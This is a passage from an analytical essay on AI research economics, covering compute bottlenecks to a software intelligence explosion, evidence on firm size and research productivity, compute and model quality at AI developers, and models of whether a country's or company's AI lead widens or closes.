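Compute may matter less than its share of spending suggests. Forethought reports that researchers asked by the AI 2027 forecasting project estimated they would slow down by about 40 percent with a tenth of their compute. That implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute instead of 0.67. With this lower exponent, an r of 1.89 would fall only to about 1.5, but an r of 1.07 would still fall below one, to about 0.8.

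Both versions assume that more AI researchers always help, even if each additional one helps less. If experiments and researchers are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. That would still be an enormous increase, but progress could not keep accelerating beyond it.

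Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labor can substitute for compute. They found that the two were good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but that laboratories needed both in nearly fixed proportions when they counted only the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Which result applies depends on whether methods that work in small experiments also work in large ones. If they do, better software makes the necessary experiments cheaper, but if they don't, laboratories still need tests at close to full size, which remain expensive.

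Some evidence suggests that innovations in AI can become more useful as training compute grows. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer with an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the largest training runs, most of the gain came from two innovations. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas arriving steadily may therefore have come from a few old ones that helped more as training runs grew. That source of progress would end if compute stopped growing. But the extrapolation covered five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test better training data, which may have contributed a large part of recent progress.

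AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half of a laboratory's training compute and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, so progress might come in spurts instead of accelerating steadily.

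Together, these points make acceleration from software alone less likely than the estimates of r suggest. They are weaker objections to acceleration when compute is also growing, and a company with rising revenue can pay for more compute. How acceleration would affect the relative positions of leaders and followers is a separate question.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most valuable missing number is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves inside the leading laboratories. Every few months, the laboratories could report how much compute their best system needs to complete a fixed set of unpublished research tasks. They could also publish the training compute of past models, including the compute used to generate training data. Repeating the measurements at several sizes of training run would distinguish gains due to new ideas from gains due to old ideas working better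 at a larger scale.

To measure research inputs, outsiders need to know how each laboratory divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last. Figures for total research spending, adjusted for changes in wages and the price of compute, would also help.

A laboratory could test how much compute matters by randomly giving similar teams different amounts of compute and AI labour. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Typical answers of 26 percent for researchers and 59 percent for compute would match the formula in which compute has an exponent of two thirds.

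A laboratory could also run an experiment to check whether the 15 percent threshold is met. When a new model is ready, the laboratory could give it to a random half of its research teams while the other half kept the old one. If the new model scored two points higher on the capability index, the teams with it would need to make about a third more progress than the others to reach the threshold.

Once AI does nearly all of the research on a fixed set of chips, the most direct evidence will be how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If the first doubling took six months and λ were 1, the sixth would take 4.8 months at an r of 1.07 and 12.2 months at an r of 0.83. After one doubling, the difference would be only about a month, too small to tell the two cases apart, so a laboratory would have to record its progress from the start.

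## Whether larger research organisations get more from each dollar

The argument that size brings better ideas is based on the assumption that an enterprise with twice the research budget does about twice as much useful research. The parameter λ allows for a smaller increase, but most of the calculations use an assumed value for it. Economists have compared research at large and small firms since the 1960s, and most have found that large firms produce fewer innovations per research dollar. A large firm may still earn more from each dollar because it can use each innovation on more output.

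### Fewer innovations, used more widely

*The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, reviews the evidence. Among publicly listed American firms in the same industry, one with 10 percent higher sales typically spends 10 percent more on research. Yet patents per research dollar fall as research budgets grow, so it is puzzling that large firms spend as big a share of their sales on research as small firms do.

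Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, explained the puzzle by cost spreading. Suppose every research project costs $1 million. The best one lowers a product's unit cost by $1, the second best by 50 cents, the third by 33 cents, and so on. A firm that sells 10 million units saves exactly $1 million from the tenth project, so it stops there. A firm that sells 100 million units continues to the hundredth.

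| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $10 million | $100 million |
| Cost reduction per unit | $2.93 | $5.19 |
| Cost reduction per unit for each $1 million of research | 29 cents | 5 cents |
| Total saving per dollar of research | $2.93 | $5.19 |

The large firm's research produces less than a fifth as much improvement per dollar as a small firm's, but each dollar saves the large firm 77 percent more. Ten small firms all working on the same ten projects would also spend $100 million in total, but their costs would fall by only $2.93 per unit.

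The large firm's advantage depends on firms using their discoveries themselves. If a small firm could license its improvements to everyone else, it could spread the cost of research just as widely as a large one. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, also from 1996, Cohen and Klepper argue that improvements to a production process are harder to sell than new products, so the value of a process improvement depends more on how much the firm itself produces. A secret method for running a model with less compute is a process improvement, and a large AI developer can use it on more chips.

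### What large firms work on

In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, Akcigit and Kerr (2018) matched patents to census records for 23,927 American firms that received at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They distinguished internal innovation, which improves a firm's existing products, from external innovation, which adds products it does not yet make. In their data, larger firms cited their own earlier patents more often and devoted a smaller share of research to areas where they had no revenue.

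Larger firms also had fewer patents per employee, and a smaller share of their patents were major, meaning among the 10 percent that other firms cited most. That share averages about 10 percent, and it is about 1.1 percentage points lower at a firm with 370 employees than at one with 17. Akcigit and Kerr estimate that a major innovation costs 25 percent more at a firm at the 90th percentile of size, with more than 500 employees, than at the median firm, with about 70. This is a modest increase for a firm at least seven times as large.

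The figures for patents per employee probably exaggerate the disadvantage of size. A firm with two employees and one patent has half a patent per employee, but two-person firms that tried and failed to invent anything are missing from the sample. Large firms are rarely missing for this reason, because almost any large research programme produces at least one patent.

*Big firms have different incentives*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, describes a study that avoids this problem. Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag paired inventors of similar age, pay and patenting record, one of whom moved to a large, established firm and the other to a young one. Those at established firms went on to apply for 6 percent fewer patents and earn 13 percent more, so each patent cost about 20 percent more in pay. Since the inventors were so similar, the firms probably gave them different work. Some of it may have been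 process improvements, which firms are less likely to patent.

The comparison mixes size with age, and age may matter just as much. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), young small firms received 2.42 times as many patent citations per dollar of accumulated research as young large firms. But young large firms received 2.12 times as many as old large firms, and about as many as old small firms. (The office represents small businesses within the US government.) OpenAI and Anthropic are large but young, so evidence from long-established corporations may be too pessimistic about them.

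Some studies find that large firms get more from each research dollar. Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger, in *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, measured research productivity by research's effect on revenue instead of counting patents. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2016) reports their estimate that 10 percent more revenue raises research productivity by 0.14 percent. At that rate, a firm ten times as large would be only about 3 percent more productive. We would expect such a small difference if large firms produce fewer innovations per dollar but roughly make up for it by using each one more widely.

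*R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Vernon and Grabowski, 1995) found that larger firms spent less on research for each approved drug. *Research Scientist Productivity and Firm Size* found that inventors in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors were more productive at larger firms. Research in these industries needs expensive equipment and testing, as AI research does, so they may be a better guide to AI than the average industry.

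### Communication and Brooks's law

Even with enough good projects for everyone, a larger organisation loses time to communication and duplicated work. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a team of 10 and 4,950 for a team of 100. Suppose each pair must talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. A team of 10 has 355 hours a week left for other work and a team of 40 has 820, but a team of 60 has only 630.

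Organisations avoid this by dividing people into smaller groups. If 1,000 people form 100 teams of 10, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, the number of links falls from 499,500 to 9,450. But two teams may then spend months on the same problem without knowing it.

New people also need training. Fred Brooks, who had worked on the operating system for IBM's 360 computers, wrote about this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. For example, a manager might add five engineers to a team of 10 that has one month of work left. If the newcomers produce nothing for the first month and each takes up half of an experienced engineer's time, the project finishes about five days late. With four months of work left, the larger team would finish more than three weeks early.

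Brooks's law is therefore a stronger argument against sudden growth than against size. A laboratory that doubles its staff does most of the training once and may keep the new researchers for years, although communication continues to take up staff time.

### Whether AI removes these costs

In *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue that AI development has largely escaped Brooks's law. Traditional software has many parts, and the teams that build them must coordinate. An AI model improves with data and compute, so a small team can spend far more money without hiring many people. Casado and Nagaraj report that the larger AI companies have nearly three times as much annualized revenue per employee as other software and technology companies. The figure comes from internal data at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests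 in AI companies. Casado is a partner there.

Their argument is plausible for a single training run. But revenue per employee is a poor measure of what a dollar of research achieves, because AI companies spend so much on chips. At Anthropic, compute costs several times as much as staff. If a company replaced half its employees with chips that cost the same, and its revenue didn't change, its revenue per employee would double without the company becoming any more productive.

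Someone also has to decide which experiments get compute, and that becomes harder as more teams have ideas to test. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2026) models the gain from AI as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If people spend a tenth of a project's time deciding what to do next, and AI does everything else instantly, the project becomes only ten times as fast.

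AI copies could reduce the disadvantages of size more than Casado and Nagaraj's small teams do. A new copy has all the original's knowledge, so it needs none of the training that was the main cause of delay in the late-project example. But copies still have to keep up with each other's findings. If each of 100 copies reads a 1,000-token report from every other copy, they read about 10 million tokens in total. With 1,000 copies, the total is about 1 billion. They could read one shared summary instead, but it would leave things out, and copies that rely on it may duplicate work, as separate human teams do.

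Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots. If 100 independent reviewers each have a 1 percent chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If the reviewers are instead copies of a model that cannot recognise that kind of flaw, all 100 will miss it.

Partial overlap matters too. Suppose that n reviewers each estimate how well a method will work, and that the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ (rho). Their average is as accurate as the average of

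n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent reviewers, 100 are worth 4.8, and no number of copies is worth more than 5. If ρ is 0.05, as it might be for people with different training, 100 reviewers are worth about 17. This limit applies to judging ideas, not to carrying them out, since 1,000 copies can still run 1,000 different experiments. An enterprise could also lower ρ by using several different models, though it might have to buy some of them from rivals.

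### Compute and results at AI developers

If larger research organisations had a strong advantage, the developers with the most compute should have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
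|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranking fits the prediction fairly well, but Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic and did much worse. *Mark Zuckerberg's Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta raised its planned capital spending to at least $130 billion in July 2026. That month Meta also released version 1.1 of its Muse Spark model, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google easily outdid it on most tasks. The article is hostile to Meta, and much of the $130 billion supports the company's other businesses. Still, Meta's research laboratory had plenty of compute, except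 by the standard of the two leaders.

Anthropic competed with OpenAI despite having about two thirds as much compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's heavy spending. But OpenAI had around a billion users to serve, and only about half of its compute went to research and development. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on research in 2025. If Anthropic divided its chips the same way as its budget, OpenAI had only about 20 percent more research compute, which makes their similar results less surprising.

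The Chinese developers had far less compute, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

Small developers get good results per dollar partly by imitating the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A follower that learns which of the leader's experiments succeeded can skip many of the failed ones.

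Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), doubts that small laboratories are also better at finding new ideas. Small laboratories have a stronger reason to look for methods that save compute, and they lose less money if an untried method fails because their training runs are cheaper. But large laboratories can test more ideas at scale, and Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important innovations. Large laboratories also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The higher pay may attract better people, but it also means that a dollar buys less of their time, as with the inventors who moved to established firms.

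Meta's case shows that a large budget does not guarantee a leading model, but a handful of companies is too few to estimate how much an extra dollar usually achieves. With five companies, the correlation between compute and results would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Success also attracts investment, so a developer may have more compute because its models are good.

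### Separating compute from technique

A comparison of hundreds of models can go further. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and estimated an equation of the form

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

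The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures techniques that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. All else equal, ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 69 percent, or from 80 to 90 percent.

Differences in compute explained 32 percent of the variation in performance across all the models, and differences between developers explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample. At the frontier, compute mattered much more. The next table breaks down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

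| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Techniques shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the entire gain. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, and Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. By contrast, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the website LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

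The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than its estimated compute would predict. OpenAI may have used its compute inefficiently, or the estimate may be too high. An estimate 44 times too high would account for the whole −1.3, and the contribution of compute would then fall from 2.9 to 1.6. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but technique would account for more than a third of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 models whose compute figures came from the source used for GPT-4.5, compute remained the main driver at the frontier, though the exclusion also removed several leading closed models.

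Differences in technique were large among smaller models. Microsoft got as much from one unit of compute as small developers got from 60 units, while DeepSeek got as much as they got from 2.3. Microsoft's figure may overstate its advantage, because its small Phi models were trained partly on text written by larger models, whose compute the calculation leaves out. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the equation implies advantages of about 9-fold to 13-fold over small developers, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three or to rule out the possibility that they have no advantage.

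Efficiency also varied within companies. After accounting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. A company that has found a good technique evidently does not benefit equally from it in every model.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether developers of larger models had better techniques, and found no sign that they did. If anything, those developers were less efficient, though not to a statistically significant degree. A large developer's advantage in this period therefore seems to have come mainly from the compute it could buy. The study ended in March 2025 and left out models trained to reason at length before answering, so this may have changed. When the researchers added ten such models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

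## Whether a lead widens or closes

An enterprise that leads because it has more compute or better techniques can still lose that lead. The outcome depends largely on whether its size also makes it grow faster than its rivals.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Suppose one economy produces 60 units of output a year and another produces 40. If both grow exponentially, with output rising by 5 percent every year, the larger one will still produce 60 percent of the total a century from now.

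In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with output. If the growth rate is k times output, an economy that starts at Y0 produces after t years

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

With k = 0.001, the larger economy at first grows by 6 percent a year and the smaller one by 4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63 percent |
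| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93 percent |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always 8.3 years behind. This constant delay matters more and more because the larger economy grows so much in 8.3 years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* links this pattern to increasing returns. If an enterprise always spends a tenth of its output on new inputs and produces 100 units of output from 100 units of input, it adds 10 units of input, an increase of 10 percent. If doubling its inputs quadruples its output, it produces 400 units from 200 and adds 40, an increase of 20 percent. With weaker increasing returns, where doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.1, the growth rate would rise only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

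In the first example, the enterprises Large and Small both doubled their spending each year, and the ratio between them stayed the same despite increasing returns. If each could have spent only what it earned, Large would have grown faster than Small. A lead therefore widens by itself when an enterprise has increasing returns and funds its growth from its own output.

The inputs must also increase when output does. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that people used to be such an input. More output supported a larger population, which found more ideas, so growth accelerated for thousands of years. After about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback.

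No economy can follow the equation for long. In the example, the larger economy's output would become infinite after 16.7 years. Physical limits would slow its growth before then, and the smaller economy could start to catch up.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain such an advantage just by growing faster, without attacking anyone. If growth became hyperbolic and countries neither traded nor shared technology, the largest economy would eventually produce almost all of the world's output.

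But countries trade, so the relevant unit is a group of trading partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters formed a single bloc, the American share would fall from 25 to 10 percent in ten years, according to the equation above. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and never came near half of world output. A coalition is more realistic, because the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

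No country is self-sufficient. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised companies in many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with 60 percent of the total would keep that share, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. This assumes that trade matters equally to both sides. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a tie at 20 each.

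Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy the leader's technologies, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales and keep other countries from buying a robot and taking it apart.

AI might make this even harder. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their systems to foreign manufacturers. The new machines would then be in Germany, for instance, even if an American AI had designed them.

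He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

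In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI 2027 forecast, thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a six-month lead when AI progress became extremely fast, and if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that software progress must eventually slow down, and then other countries would get equally good AI. If building the new industries then took many years, those countries would have time to catch up. The two therefore disagree mainly about how quickly an economy run by AI could build factories and robots.

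Even an overwhelming economic lead may not give a country what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, but nuclear weapons keep the United States from dominating either country. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead might eventually find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also cautions that the first country to build human-level AI must still find uses for it that are worth the cost.

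### One company against everyone else

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's chips. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work, but it would still need machines, buildings and vehicles.

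The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it, slightly more than Anthropic expects to spend in total in the coming years, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

and would own more than everyone else combined. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If capital doubled every two months, the company would end up with about $23 trillion, and if it doubled once a year, with $1.7 trillion.

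Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AI matches human abilities would be about one year. He called the company's success plausible but unlikely, since it would also have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention. He later decided to count the time only from the end of rapid software progress, because the company would still be ahead in AI until then. By then it would also have better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. This made success more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

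In the scenarios he then found most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps falling. With a constant doubling time of one month, it would reach only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion, it would need an average doubling time of about 17 days.

One advantage the company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But it depends on a government that could tax it, break it up or take it over.

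### How Sytsma models a lead

Davidson's argument requires growth that accelerates with size. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines whether a lead could widen for other reasons. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has a leader and a follower, which could be two countries or two blocs, and tracks three gaps between them:

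- The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- The hardware gap, h, measures how much more computing capacity it has.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 2.3 means ten times as much.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage. After that, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use teaches the leader how to improve its technology. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it, while the leader gradually runs out of new places to use AI. If there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year by

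change in x = g·z − d·x

change in z = u·x − s·z

Here g is the learning gained from deployment, u is the uptake of better technology, d is the diffusion of technology to the follower, and s is the saturation and imitation that close the deployment gap.

The technology gap grows if g·z is greater than d·x, which means that z/x must be above d/g. The deployment gap grows if u·x is greater than s·z, so z/x must be below u/s. Both can grow together only if there is room between these two limits, that is, if d/g is smaller than u/s. Multiplying both sides by g and s gives

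g·u > d·s

If learning times uptake is greater than diffusion times saturation, any lead eventually grows. If it is smaller, the lead disappears.

The table shows the leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's when d and s are both 0.2. Both gaps start at 0.5, so the leader's technology is initially 1.65 times as good.

| g and u | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |
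| 0.2 each | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| 0.3 each | 3.9 times | 40 times |

These results do not require AI that improves itself. In all three rows d is positive, so the technology gap would close if deployment did not keep adding to it. Self-improving AI would make d negative, because the gap would grow even without deployment. The condition would then always hold, since g, u and s are not negative.

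Hardware changes the feedback. If the leader doesn't have enough chips to use AI as widely as it wants, h takes the place of z. The leader can still pull ahead by spending its extra income on chips. Let v measure how strongly a gap in income adds to the hardware gap, and c how quickly the hardware gap closes by itself. If other investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is x + h, so the equations become

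change in x = g·h − d·x

change in h = v·(x + h) − c·h

By the same reasoning, the lead grows if g·v > d·(c − v). If g is 0.5 and both d and c are 0.2, v must be above about 0.057. On Sytsma's scale, this means spending nearly 6 percent of national income each year on additional AI infrastructure. For comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4 percent of world output in late 2025.

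### Results of the simulations

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent of the runs, the gap was closing. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28 percent, the lead was growing, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

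A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps closed, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When investment adjusted quickly, 46 percent of runs reached the 100-fold gap with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year head start.

Sytsma sorted the runs with a 100-fold gap by cause.

| Cause of the widening lead | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI, alone or with other causes | 1,942 | 96 percent |
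| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4 percent |
| Learning from deployment | 2 | 0.1 percent |

Learning from deployment was rarely enough because the leader usually ran short of hardware first. A shorter account by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and every positive value counts as self-improving AI. About 62 percent of the runs, or 2,500, therefore had self-improving AI by assumption. Of those, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the others. The 5 percent is the relevant figure for someone who thinks that AI will not improve itself faster than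 followers can copy it.

Whether a lead widens depends partly on the returns to research, r. When two enterprises have the same compute and their AI does all the research, the one with better AI improves faster only if r is above one. To widen its lead this way, it must also improve faster than its rival can copy. The estimates of r do not establish whether it is above one.

The ranges for learning and uptake are even less certain. Sytsma let both g and u vary from zero to one because there is no historical evidence on either. With diffusion and saturation in the middle of their ranges, a lead grows once g and u each reach about 0.18. If g were one, an enterprise that used AI twice as widely as its rival would double its technological lead every year from learning by use alone. That seems far too fast, given that many laboratories overtook GPT-4 even though OpenAI had far more users.

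### When the follower acts

Sytsma also simulated what would happen if the follower intervened once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research, learning and hardware investment. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of markets in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

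| Policy and strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Denial, medium | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Denial, strong | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Containment, weak | under 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Containment, medium | under 1 percent | 15 percent |
| Containment, strong | under 1 percent | 19 percent |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on deployment and hardware, because it weakens several parts of the feedback at once. It is much less effective against self-improving AI, where the technology gap would keep growing even without the other feedbacks. Medium denial delayed the 100-fold gap by about five years without self-improving AI, but by less than one year with it.

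With self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the extreme outcomes if the follower acted early, twice as many as when it acted at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this less clearly for leads without self-improving AI. In those cases, strong denial was about equally effective over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

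The figures without self-improving AI come from only about 80 runs. The simulation also leaves out what denial would cost the follower and how the leader might retaliate, so it probably makes forceful policies look more attractive than they are.

### Three assumptions that favour a widening lead

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, and Davidson's argument also relies on AI that can do nearly all mental and physical work. Suppose that for every human worker, the leader has AI that can do the work of 99 people and the follower has AI that can do the work of 9. The leader's advantage depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human workers, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

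| Elasticity of substitution between AI and people | Leader's effective labour compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10 times |
| 2 | 7.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.1 times |

In the last row, people still have to do some essential tasks, so 11 times as much AI gives the leader only 10 percent more effective labour. Sytsma relaxes the assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that analysis covers only cases like the second row, where enough AI can make up for a shortage of people. If the elasticity is below one, the effect of deployment on income shrinks as deployment grows, so a lead in deployment cannot produce a 100-fold gap in income.

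Sytsma also keeps all the parameters constant for 20 years. In the earlier example, where g and u were both 0.3, the lead grew. If the leader had learned most of what it could from deployment and g fell to 0.1, g·u would be 0.03, below the 0.04 for d·s, and the lead would start to shrink. If better AI learned more from each use, g could rise instead, and a shrinking lead could start to grow. Similarly, k in the hyperbolic equation would fall if ideas became much harder to find.

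The assumption about catch-up may matter most. In Sytsma's model, the follower closes the same fraction of the technology gap each year, however large the gap is. A follower that is far behind might close a larger fraction, because it has more to gain from copying and can start with the easiest technologies. Suppose d rises by 0.1 for each unit of x instead of staying at 0.2, while g and u are 0.3 and s is 0.2. The lead then stops growing when x reaches 2.5, where the leader's technology is about 12 times the follower's level. Sytsma accepts that stronger catch-up of this kind would make a widening lead less common and turn endless divergence into a large but stable gap. But a follower might fall so far behind that it lacks the skills and equipment to copy anything.

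Whether a lead widens or closes also depends on how fast the follower can copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and copies about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, while also doing its own research. At first, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

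Copying alone would close about 72 percent of a gap in a year at Gan's rate, but only 26 percent at the fastest rate Sytsma considers. The two models measure technology on different scales, and Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario instead of estimating it from data. Still, the measured lags of a few months between leading and open-weight models are easier to reconcile with fast copying. With Gan's rate in Sytsma's model, g and u would each have to be about 0.54, instead of 0.18, for a lead to grow.

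Both arguments also assume that growth depends on a country's own income. This may be reasonable for a large country, but an AI company that is behind can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up. Anthropic, for example, had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025, but its spending on compute was growing faster. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about 17 months, whereas under hyperbolic growth OpenAI's lead would widen.

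### Signs of a widening lead

The simplest test is to measure the ratio of leader to follower on at least three evenly spaced dates, since two measurements cannot show whether the lead is growing faster or slower. If the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and then to 1.8, the leader is pulling ahead at an increasing rate, as we would expect if the lead reinforced itself. If the third figure is only 1.63, the leader may only be using up a temporary advantage.

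Ratios show a change only after it has happened, so Sytsma recommends also measuring the feedbacks behind it. To estimate g, a developer could train a model with and without data from its users and compare the two versions. To estimate u, it could measure how much more customers use a model when it improves. The time followers take to adopt particular advances gives d, and the spread of AI use in the follower's economy helps to estimate s. For hardware, it matters how much of each extra dollar of income goes into new chips and whether followers can raise as much money elsewhere.

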